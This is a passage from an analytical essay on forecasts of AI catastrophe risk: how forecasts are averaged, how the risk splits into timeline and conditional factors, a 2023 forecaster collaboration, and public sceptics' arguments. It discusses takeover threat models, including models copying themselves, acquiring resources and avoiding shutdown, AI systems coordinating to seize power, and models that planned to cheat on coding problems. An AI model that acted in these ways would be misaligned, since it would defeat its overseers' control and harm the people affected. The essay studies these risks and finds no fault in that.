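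About half of the artificial forecasts put the risk below 3%, while about 5% of them put it at 50% or more. Low forecasts are common because one very low answer is enough to make the product small, and a very high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% comes from the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, we turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the odds of all 5,000 forecasts together, take the 5,000th root and convert the result back into a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts is about 9.6%.

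Uncertainty about independent steps makes low results more common, but it doesn't lower the expected probability. Suppose an argument has two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the other. The total risk is then equally likely to be 4%, 16%, 16% or 64%. Three of these four possibilities are below 25%, and the geometric mean of the four odds gives a probability of 19%. But in 100 futures of each kind, we would expect 4, 16, 16 and 64 catastrophes, or 100 out of 400. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 25%, the same as if we gave both steps 50% and ignored the uncertainty.

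The arithmetic mean is the right average here because it weights each possible level of risk by its probability, just as the two-factor identity weights the risk with and without transformative AI. The essay's results show that 1.6% is too low, because a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50% contributes at least 2.5 percentage points by itself.

The author argues in defence that the spread matters more than any average. Someone whose house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year might buy expensive insurance. If they learn that one electrician's houses have a 50% risk and all others have 1%, they should find out who did the wiring before buying it. The author likewise wants funders to find out whether AI risk is high or low, and to prepare different plans for each case. This is good advice, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe.

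The author also argues that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine different people's forecasts, and weakly prefers it. It has performed well in comparisons on large sets of forecasts. But each of the 5,000 forecasts mixes answers from up to six people, so they don't represent different people's opinions. The essay treats them as worlds we might be living in, and we need the arithmetic mean to combine the risks of different possible worlds.

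Mixing people's answers at random also treats the steps as unrelated, but respondents who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. Ignoring that correlation is much like failing to condition on earlier steps. When the author instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3%, nearly twice the 9.6% from the mixed forecasts. The author acknowledges that correlated answers are a serious problem for the method.

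All of these figures are conditional risks, because the survey's premise was that AGI had arrived. For a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance, the timeline share is 14% if the conditional risk is 1.6%, and 28% if it is 17.3%.

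## Can doubt about timing reappear inside the conditional risk?

A forecaster might expect very capable AI by 2060 but think it will take another 300 years before AI could overpower anyone. Their timeline factor is high and their conditional risk for this century is tiny, so the two-factor method groups them with people who think advanced AI is safe. But their estimate is low because of doubt about when AI could overpower people, and the timeline factor covers only when very capable AI arrives. A 2023 follow-up to the existential risk tournament suggests that some sceptics think roughly this way.

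### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree look together for evidence that would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field well.

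The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing on an online forum and meeting in pairs for video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, but neither side had changed its estimates much. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously.

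Participants also estimated the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. Dividing each group's total by its timeline factor gives a ceiling on its conditional risk:

- Sceptics: 0.12% / 90% ≈ 0.13%
- Concerned: 20% / 88% ≈ 23%

The sceptics' timeline share is under 2%. The concerned group's estimate is 167 times the sceptics', and timelines explain none of that gap, since the sceptics were slightly more confident that powerful AI would arrive. These are ratios of medians, so they may not describe any one person. But the highest final estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and using the median timeline would raise it only to about 2.2%.

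### A second milestone, centuries later

The same participants also said when, if ever, they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future. Displacement meant that AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics said "never".

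The sceptics therefore accepted that a first milestone would probably come this century, but doubted that a second would follow for hundreds of years. They gave several reasons. Some expected a "long tail" of important tasks that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others thought AI would master physical work much later than mental work, and that it would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. Some also doubted that people would use powerful AI widely. The sceptics gave a median 20% chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 but that it would not be widely deployed, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group's median was 4%.

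The concerned group expected a much shorter gap because AI could speed up its own development. Kim, a sceptic (all the names are aliases), replied that books, trucks and computer chips also help people make more books, trucks and chips, yet none led to explosive growth. Kim added that AI companies could already hire many more clever people if they thought it worth the money. Xander, from the concerned group, answered that AI researchers would be far cheaper than human ones, and that building a data centre takes much less time than raising a person. Another sceptic, Dean, pointed out that data centres and chip factories still take years to build.

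However, Dean's delays are measured in years, and the sceptics' two milestones are at least three centuries apart, so most of the gap must come from the sceptics' other reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has yet to explain the gap, and has only a preliminary answer based on written comments and three follow-up calls.

### Splitting the estimate into three factors

One way to make this kind of doubt visible is to add a factor for the second milestone. Let T be the arrival of powerful AI by the stated date, and let O be AI becoming able to overpower or displace humanity within the horizon. Then:

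P(D) = P(T) × P(O|T) × P(D|T and O) + remainder

The remainder now also covers catastrophes from powerful AI that never becomes able to overpower humanity, such as a pandemic someone designs with its help. If we ignore those, the old conditional risk equals the second factor times the third.

Two more invented forecasters, Vera and Hugo, have the same timeline factor, conditional risk and total as the median sceptic:

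| | Vera | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 90% |
| AI able to overpower humanity by 2100, given powerful AI | 0.4% | 67% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, given both | 33% | 0.2% |
| Estimate of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Estimate if powerful AI were certain | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Estimate if both milestones were certain | 33% | 0.2% |

The two-factor method gives both Vera and Hugo a timeline share of under 2% and suggests that both think advanced AI is very safe. Hugo does, but Vera thinks an AI able to overpower humanity would have a one in three chance of causing a catastrophe. She is therefore more worried about such an AI than the median concerned participant seems to be about powerful AI. If we count both milestones as part of the timeline, her timeline share is 84% and Hugo's is 8%.

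A low second factor doesn't always come from doubt about timing, though. Vera might think that AI will need centuries to become that strong, or that it never will because people will always keep control of armies, factories and power supplies. Her estimate for a later date would help distinguish these views. If her 0.4% by 2100 rises to 70% by 2500, her doubt is about timing. If it stays at 0.4%, she doubts that AI will ever become that strong, and calling her a timeline sceptic would be misleading. This seems to be at least part of the doubt for the three sceptics who answered "never".

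Timing can also affect the conditional risk. James, another sceptic, said that his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He expected delays before superintelligence arrives, before it becomes misaligned, and while it tries to kill everyone. The last two delays could come after AI becomes able to overpower humanity, so a forecaster like James might still give a low risk by 2100 even if AI reached that point in 2080.

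### Are the real sceptics more like Vera or Hugo?

Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for the probability of displacement by 2100, so we have to estimate it from the median date. Suppose a sceptic gives displacement an even chance by 2450, and the same chance in each year from 2023 on if it hasn't already happened. The chance of displacement by 2100 is then about 12%. Since the sceptics' total risk of catastrophe is 0.12%, their risk given displacement by 2100 would be at most about 1%.

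On this assumption, the sceptics' timeline share rises from under 2% to 32%. The same assumption, applied to the concerned group's date of 2045, gives a 91% chance of displacement by 2100. Timing then explains about 40% of the gap between the groups, up from none.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption. A sceptic could think displacement is nearly impossible this century and becomes likely only much later. If they gave it a 1% chance by 2100, their risk given displacement could be as high as 12%, and their timeline share would be 68%. To match Vera, they would have to put that chance below 0.4%. Displacement is also an imperfect stand-in for the ability to overpower humanity, because people might hand over control willingly, and some participants said they wouldn't necessarily see displacement as bad.

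Another test of the timing explanation is what the sceptics forecast when they assumed faster progress. The sceptics gave a 2% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year by 2070, and the concerned group gave 43%. Assuming such growth occurred, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.5%, and the concerned group's was 26%. At face value, this counts against the timing explanation, because the sceptics' estimate was still very low when they assumed an economic transformation by 2070.

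But the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so a "yes" meant that people had managed to control some extremely productive systems. For this reason, Stella, a concerned participant, put the risk at 1% if the boom happened and about 20% if it didn't. The 0.5% is therefore weak evidence of what the sceptics would expect from AI that could overpower people.

A question about dangerous abilities is more useful. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for such abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this had a 1% chance of happening, compared with 25% for the concerned group. If it did happen, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 would be 1%, about ten times their usual figure. (An earlier version of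 the question, on which they spent about ten minutes instead of an hour, gave 0.25%.)

Individual sceptics reacted very differently. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5% and Gus from 0.5% to 5%, while Flint would go only from 1.1% to 1.3%. Kim's estimate would rise 250-fold on news of an ability that falls well short of overpowering humanity. Timing may not explain the whole rise, because an AI that avoids shutdown is also evidence about how AI behaves. Even after the rise, Kim's and Gus's estimates would be far below Vera's 33%.

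Gus also estimated a later step, the chance that a sentient, superintelligent AI would seek human extinction. He put it at 15%, and wrote that such an AI might have any number of aims. His total was 0.5%, so if extinction had to come about in this way, the other steps would have a combined probability of about 3%. Those steps include the arrival of such an AI before 2100, which he thought might require new conceptual breakthroughs, and its success in killing everyone, which he thought would be very hard. We can't tell from his numbers how much doubt about timing contributes to the low 3% figure.

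Blake, another sceptic, discussed the same question with Wesley, a concerned participant, in a recorded call. Blake compared forecasting extinction by 2100 to predicting that a speeding car will crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1. A crash at some point might not be surprising, but one in that particular stretch would be. He also thought it suspicious that the forecast period was about as long as a human life.

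Wesley pointed out that Blake's estimate was only 1.5% even for a much smaller catastrophe, the death of 60% of humanity. The difficulty of killing the last survivors couldn't explain that, so Wesley concluded that they must disagree mainly about how soon AI could kill that many people. Blake said it was "a mix". He also wasn't sure that people would invent adequate safeguards in time, and Wesley couldn't see how these views led to an estimate of one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was keeping most of his probability for outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Wesley then asked why nearly all of those outcomes should be good. That question is hard for Blake to answer, and it has little to do with timing.

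Most of the real sceptics therefore seem to fall between Vera and Hugo. Doubt about the second milestone could easily account for a third of the distance between their estimates and certainty, far more than the two-factor method gives. But they also doubted that AI would want to kill people, that it could reach everyone, and that society would fail to respond. Those doubts would keep many of their estimates low even if both milestones came early.

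### What the thousand-year question does not show

The researchers also asked about a wider group of severe harms over the next thousand years. The groups' totals were surprisingly close:

| Severe harm from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

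(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

The answers don't show that the groups agree about the danger and disagree only about its date, because the question counted far more than existential catastrophe. It included AI causing the population to fall below half its 2023 level, and average life satisfaction in the median country falling below 4 out of 10, from about 5.7 in 2020–2022. One example was a global surveillance state that people create on purpose with the help of AI.

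Participants also estimated each harm separately for the period before 2100. The sceptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction (misuse by humans, deliberate killing by AI and accidents) add up to less than 0.1%. Their medians for very low well-being add up to 6.5%, and they gave 1% for the loss of half the population. In the concerned group, extinction makes up about two thirds of the total. No such breakdown exists for later centuries, so the sceptics' 30% could consist mostly of futures in which people survive with very low well-being.

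The dates don't fit the timing explanation very well either. About half of the sceptics' probability of severe harm falls before 2200, although their median date for displacement is 2450. After 2200, their probability per century drops to about 2.4%. If they were mainly worried about AI that had taken over, we would expect more of the harm to come later. Much of the harm they feared probably doesn't require AI to displace anyone.

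There is some evidence that the sceptics' estimates of extinction itself also rise with a longer horizon. Blake said he had given 4% for extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform, about twenty times his 0.2% for existential catastrophe by 2100. He said other superforecasters there also gave far higher estimates for the later date. The two questions may have differed in other ways, but this comparison is more relevant here than the thousand-year total.

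Summaries can hide these differences. 80,000 Hours' newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* describes the 30% as a chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes". It also lists the 90% chance of powerful AI alongside superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from the 2022 tournament. A reader who divides 0.38% by 90% will get a conditional risk of 0.42%, but the two numbers come from different studies with different participants.

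### The objection that AGI is not a milestone

Adding a second milestone doesn't help if the idea of milestones is wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They write that if AGI were as momentous as people say, it should be obvious when someone has built it. Yet when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, people disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. They think AGI doesn't mark a sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

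Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to depend on how it spreads. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on their work, separates the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the products people build with it, such as AI code editors. Early adoption comes next, and then a longer period in which people adapt to the technology. A summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) likewise says that the important effects will depend on long-term diffusion rather than sudden breakthroughs.

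Narayanan and Kapoor also divide "intelligence" into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep most control even when AI is very capable. Their distinction resembles the one between the first and second milestones above, except that they see power as something people can withhold from AI. For them, a low second factor would reflect human choices as well as slow progress.

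If they are right, "the risk of catastrophe given AGI" is conditional on an event that has no particular consequences. Someone could give a very low estimate just because they expect little to happen in the years after AGI arrives, and a reader would mistake this for confidence that advanced AI is safe.

People who are worried about AI can also reject AGI as a milestone. In February 2026, Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* reported that Yoshua Bengio doubted AGI would be the next big breakthrough, because AI's abilities are uneven. But he also said AI may already have dangerous capabilities. If he is right, some of the danger belongs in the remainder.

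One could reply that a threshold doesn't need to be a sudden change. Scientists can ask how much damage to expect if warming exceeds two degrees, even though nothing special happens at exactly two degrees. The two-factor identity works with any test that puts every future on one side or the other. "Better than humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains" is arbitrary but usable if forecasters agree on how to judge it. The adversarial collaboration left that judgment to a panel of economists, and would have counted powerful AI as achieved once more than 60% of them agreed that it had been.

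This reply answers the claim that such conditional estimates are meaningless, but it does less to justify using a single one to measure how dangerous advanced AI is. "Powerful AI by 2100" covers both an AI that barely passes the test in 2099 and one that passes in 2040 and then spreads through the economy and the armed forces for sixty years. The conditional risk is an average over all these futures, and two forecasters can disagree about it because they imagine different futures. This would matter less if the milestone were sharp, since most of the consequences would follow soon after it.

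It is better to ask for the conditional risk at several thresholds and horizons. If a forecaster's answer changes sharply between two of them, as Vera's would, the doubt that matters most is about what separates them. The three-factor version is the simplest way to do this, and it works even if both milestones are reached gradually.

The objection is also weaker when the test for AI's arrival is based on its effects instead of its abilities. Under such a test, transformative AI can't arrive until its effects have spread, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about diffusion would lower the timeline factor, as doubts about AGI's impact did under the 2022 growth test.

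Slow diffusion is also weak evidence about how large AI's effects will eventually be. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that diffusion can be slow, especially where safety matters, and that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about speed, give the second factor a low value for 2100, and still think that an AI able to overpower humanity would probably do so.

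The second factor also has a practical weakness. Economists can judge whether AI outperforms people at most kinds of work, but nobody can easily check whether AI could overpower humanity until it tries. Forecasters would need observable substitutes, such as the METR question about copying, resources and shutdown, and each would bring back some of the disagreement about where to set the threshold.

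## Which public sceptics rest their case on timelines?

The best-known critics of AI warnings rarely put numbers on both the arrival of advanced AI and the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Most offer a rough date or a verdict on the danger, and hardly any give the second number. We need both numbers to calculate a timeline share, and we can't infer a missing probability from a scornful tone, so we have to sort these critics by the reasons they give. Fewer of them rest their case on timelines than their most famous remarks suggest.

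### A survey about dates

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts don't see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. His evidence was an anonymous survey that the AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, had sent to 193 of its fellows that March, 80 of whom replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI asked only one question, which was when the fellows thought "we will achieve" superintelligence. It quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect far smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field.

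| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and took the late dates as evidence that the fellows saw no threat. In their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, although he was worried about superintelligence. Bostrom, whose book Etzioni was criticising, thought that experts' median dates gave too little probability to late arrival, so by Etzioni's reasoning both he and Russell would count as seeing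 no threat.

The survey measured only the timeline factor, and only roughly. Fellows who expected superintelligence in 2060 would have given the same answer as those who expected it in 2500, whether they thought it harmless or 90% likely to end in disaster. Only the 20 who answered "never" told Etzioni anything definite about the total risk, and even they might have worried about weaker AI. Dafoe and Russell add that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That wording exaggerates a little, since people can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

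Dafoe and Russell cite Bostrom's own survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers as evidence about danger. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity on balance, or extremely bad (an existential catastrophe). Unlike Etzioni's figures, this estimate is conditional on human-level AI being built. But it covers mildly bad outcomes as well as the worst ones, so these researchers may have put the risk of catastrophe far below 15%.

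In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. He didn't defend the inference that AI is safe because superintelligence is far off.

Etzioni had already made a more relevant argument, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), that the popular dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". If a system can be extremely intelligent without acting on its own account, superintelligence could be fairly safe even if it arrived tomorrow, which is a reason for a low conditional risk. But according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Etzioni also thought AI had a long way to go before anyone should worry about turning the world over to machines. He doubted both that superintelligence was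 close and that it would be dangerous, and without numbers we can't tell which doubt mattered more to him.

### Is it too early to worry?

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and Coursera, gave the best-known version of the argument that worry is premature. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he says he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He says people may have colonised Mars in a few hundred years and be dying of pollution there, but nobody can work on that productively now. He allows that some AI might turn evil hundreds or thousands of years from now. Fortune (2016) reported that when he repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, he admitted robots might some day be intelligent enough for people to worry about being killed by them.

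The argument has two premises, that the danger is far off and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Neither concerns how dangerous advanced AI would be once it arrived. Ng's Mars analogy even allows for serious harm, since people are dying in the colony he imagines. Someone could make the same argument whether they put the risk of catastrophe, given advanced AI, at 90% or at one in a million. At most, the argument shows that people should work on something else for now.

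Even as advice about priorities, the argument needs both a distant expected date and warning signs that appear early enough. If making AI safe takes 20 years of work and the signs come 10 years before dangerous AI, people who wait for the signs will start too late, whether those signs are 5 or 200 years away. Dafoe and Russell show how short the warning can be with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One example doesn't show that experts are usually this wrong. But Ng wrote, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, that nobody could predict when the breakthrough his field was hoping for would come. If so, it is hard to be confident of plenty of warning.

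The second premise has better support. Ege Erdil, a forecaster who had co-founded a startup to automate all work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that anyone who tried to make progress on alignment with the computing budgets of 2016 would have got nowhere. He thought the useful discoveries needed larger models. If he is right, Ng's advice may have been good at the time. But it gets worse as AI improves, because researchers have more capable systems to study. By 2025, alignment researchers could already point to useful discoveries, which weakens the comparison with pollution control on Mars.

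### Ng's own estimate has no step for arrival

The Mars comparison makes Ng sound like a timeline sceptic, but his later statements suggest that he mostly isn't one. In December 2023 he gave a US Senate forum an estimate of the risk that AI will take over and cause human extinction within 100 years. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* multiplies three probabilities:

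- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (1 in 1,000).
- The other leading systems fail to notice it or stop it (1 in 100).
- It gains the ability to kill everyone (1 in 100).

The result is 1 in 10 million. The calculation has no step for whether advanced AI arrives, and Ng's reasons for the three low numbers have little to do with dates. He thinks existing systems know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. He sees companies, universities and others getting better at identifying AI risks. He also thinks that killing everyone would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable, and that the tools for doing so are well guarded, even against a future AI.

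The first or third number could include some doubt about timing. But that doubt would be the main reason for Ng's estimate only if he gave advanced AI less than about a 1 in 3,000 chance of arriving within the century. In February 2026 he said AGI, which he defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. People who expect something within decades usually think it has a better than 1 in 3,000 chance of happening within a hundred years. If Ng gave AGI even a 50% chance, his conditional risk would be at most 1 in 5 million and his timeline share about 4%.

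Ng calls the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but believes the risk is vanishingly small regardless. The calculation also covers only one route to one outcome. Ng discusses cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons separately and gives no probabilities for them. He expects an early warning of bioweapons, because drug companies should be able to create many new cures cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist group can create a highly capable pathogen.

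Carlsmith's point about shared failures applies to Ng's second step, because the other leading systems may have the same flaw as the rogue one. Raising that step to an even chance would still make the total only 1 in 200,000. Even if the first two steps were certain, the third would keep the total at 1%. Ng also converts his figure into about one extinction every billion years. That assumes the risk is the same in every century, but people who worry about AI are worried about the century in which it overtakes humans.

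Ng's statements about timing offer a rough test of whether distant dates explain his low estimate. He once placed AI that might turn evil hundreds or thousands of years away, and in 2026 he placed AGI decades away. Yet Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that in September he called those warnings "much more science fiction than science". If distant dates had been his main reason for calm, we might expect him to be more worried now. The test is rough because he may think that AI will match human intellect within decades but turn against people only centuries later, if ever. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also put powerful AI and the displacement of humans centuries apart.

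In the same interview, Ng accused the AI industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Constantin writes that the outlet's own reporters found the latest wave of warnings to be the result of imitation rather than coordination. Even if Ng is right about the companies' motives, those motives are not evidence of when advanced AI will arrive or what it will do.

### Marcus leaves the conditional risk open

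Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's language models, is a better example of a timeline sceptic, though not a perfect one. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, he writes that "super-smart machines" are not close, but that "we haven't a clue" whether they would dominate people if they did arrive. He criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky for treating domination as the default, which he considers far from proven. He also criticises people who ridicule the risk, because he says nobody has a solid argument that it is zero or even infinitesimal.

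Marcus ranks uncontrollable superintelligence below some other AI risks because of its probability, which he calls "lowish" with a question mark, and its time horizon. He gives no numerical probability for any of these risks. If he came to expect superintelligence soon, the time horizon would no longer be a reason to rank it lower and his estimate would probably rise, but we can't say by how much.

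Regardless of timing, he also doubts that anything could cause human extinction, because humans are resourceful and live all over the globe. Covid killed only about one person in a thousand, and he doubts that even a nuclear war would kill everyone. But he holds this view loosely, noting that people have often failed to imagine things that later happened, including aeroplanes and nuclear weapons.

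His estimate of catastrophe may not be low. He defines catastrophe as an incident that kills 1% or more of the population, a tenth of the tournament's threshold, and considers it much more likely than extinction. In one of his scenarios, criminals who are betting against the stock market use AI to shut down the US power grid and the internet. The US wrongly blames Russia, and a war follows. None of this requires superintelligence. He says he is much more worried, for now, about people giving too much responsibility to mediocre AI, such as by putting language models in charge of military strategy.

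Most of this belongs in the remainder term of the two-factor identity. Long timelines don't make such risks smaller, and they leave more years in which unreliable systems do important work. Marcus is warning that AI won't be safe in the coming decades, though a reader who knows only that he thinks superintelligence is far off could easily conclude the opposite.

Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes a more recent remark, an October post in which Marcus reacted to Elon Musk's description of humanity as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence that spreads to the stars. Marcus called it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. He was evidently alarmed about what powerful people might want from AI, but he was no more precise than before and gave neither a date nor a probability.

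The economist Robin Hanson's scepticism is harder to attribute to timelines alone. In the 2025 conversation with Patel, Erdil describes a forecasting method that he says Hanson likes, which extends the trend in the share of the economy that AI has automated so far. Since that share is very small, the method suggests that full automation will take centuries. This is very strong doubt about timelines, but Erdil also credits Hanson with the idea that much of what people fear about AI is what they fear about rapid change in general. That idea questions whether AI poses a special danger, although rapid change could still go very badly.

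Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue only about arrival, so their ten steps leave the conditional risk as open as the Mars comparison does.

### People who expect AI late and still worry

Someone can have long timelines and still be seriously concerned about AI, as Russell was in 2016. Dafoe and Russell say the danger comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, because the results may be unpredictable and irreversible. They note that the mathematician Norbert Wiener stated this problem clearly in 1960 and that it was still unsolved. They add that if distance in time were a reason to ignore a danger, people should have ignored climate change too.

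Dafoe and Russell don't attach a probability to the danger, and their concern doesn't imply that Russell thought catastrophe likely. "More than 25 years" is also only a minimum for how long he expected to wait. Bostrom similarly says, in the passage that Dafoe and Russell quote, that his argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being near or on anyone being able to predict when one will come. Wallace is a clearer case because his review of Carlsmith gave numbers for both his long timelines and his high conditional risk.

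People in this position could give a lower estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe over the next decade than someone who expects AGI in three years and thinks it will be fairly safe.

### LeCun argues that people will stay in control

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, often doubts that current language models will lead to human-level intelligence, but his case against catastrophe, as Marcus recounts it, doesn't depend on that doubt. LeCun argues that the most intelligent party doesn't always end up in charge, and that people can design AI to be like a brilliant employee with no wish to dominate, so humans would always set the agenda. If he is right, a superintelligent AI would be safe whenever it arrived.

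Marcus accepts that intelligence doesn't guarantee power, but he calls the rest of LeCun's argument circular. Everyone wants AI that is brilliant and obedient, but people disagree about whether it can be built. In Marcus's view, LeCun assumes that it can without saying how. This is a fair objection, though it doesn't show that LeCun's conclusion is false. A sceptic could support the assumption with evidence that training methods reliably produce obedient systems, or that companies would have strong reasons to fix disobedient ones.

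*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes LeCun's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI as effectively zero, in contrast to the 99% given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun's figure comes with no date, so we can't calculate a ceiling on his conditional risk. If the estimate has no end date, doubt about timelines could explain little of it, because AI that arrives late could still do harm. Someone with that estimate would have to think either that such AI will almost certainly never exist or that it will almost certainly be safe, and LeCun argues for its safety.

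Other sceptics also focus on what happens after advanced AI arrives. Thorstad and Garfinkel both reviewed Carlsmith's report and estimated a low risk conditional on that arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep most of the control over even very capable AI.

### Erdil has longer timelines than his opponents, but that isn't his main reason

Erdil is known for expecting AI later than most people in his field. In 2025 he thought AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu explained part of the reasoning to Patel. Over the previous decade, AI had gained a major ability, such as playing complex games or using language, about once every three years, or once for every thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. AI seemed to need several more abilities, such as staying on track over very long tasks. But Besiroglu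 thought this computing power might grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before it took up a sizeable share of the world's output.

Erdil has since shortened his timeline. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that in November Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation sounds at least as demanding as automating remote work, so his timeline may have shortened by more than five years. In 2025 he also said AI seemed very far from being able to pick up and play a typical new video game. He now expects AI to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, in 2027.

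In the November conversation, Erdil spoke with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that it produces systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to Patel's summary, Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. In the conversation, Erdil says 10–20% over the next three years. He doubts that better software could keep multiplying progress for long without more computing power. Both agreed that even the lower figure is high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

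Erdil's median of 2040 implies at least an even chance of full automation by 2100, so timelines can't be his main reason for any low estimate of catastrophe by then. They could matter a great deal over a much shorter period. For catastrophe before 2029, a 20% chance of such an explosion would lower the estimate more than the conditional risk would, for anyone who puts that risk above 20%.

Erdil hasn't put a figure on the conditional risk in these exchanges, but in 2025 he told Patel that he expects AI to eventually drive most of the economy and be far more powerful than people. He said AI systems could probably take over if they somehow coordinated on that goal, but he doesn't think we can infer from this what they will do. He says the United States could easily invade Guatemala but doesn't because it has little to gain. AI systems that already earned almost all of the world's income would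 likewise gain little by seizing the rest, and they would damage the laws and norms that help them coordinate with one another.

Patel replied that the East India Company could have gone on trading with India's rulers and conquered them instead. He also thought AI systems would cooperate more easily with one another than with humans, since many would be copies of the same model. Erdil conceded that a takeover is possible, but said his biggest reason for doubting one was the behaviour of existing AI, which he couldn't imagine taking over. He saw no evidence for other people's expectation that AI will become misaligned as it becomes superintelligent. Patel mentioned OpenAI research in which models planned to cheat on coding problems. Erdil compared the models to students who find the answer key on the back of a test.

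His comparison may explain the cheating, but it isn't entirely reassuring, since students who cheat when it is easy might do other things when those become easy too. The good behaviour of current AI should lower the conditional risk somewhat, but current systems couldn't take over if they tried, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about systems that could. Patel's 2026 summary lists this as another important crux between Erdil and Kokotajlo. They disagreed about how well AI would treat humans if it vastly outnumbered and outthought them, and about how much it matters that current models mostly seem nice.

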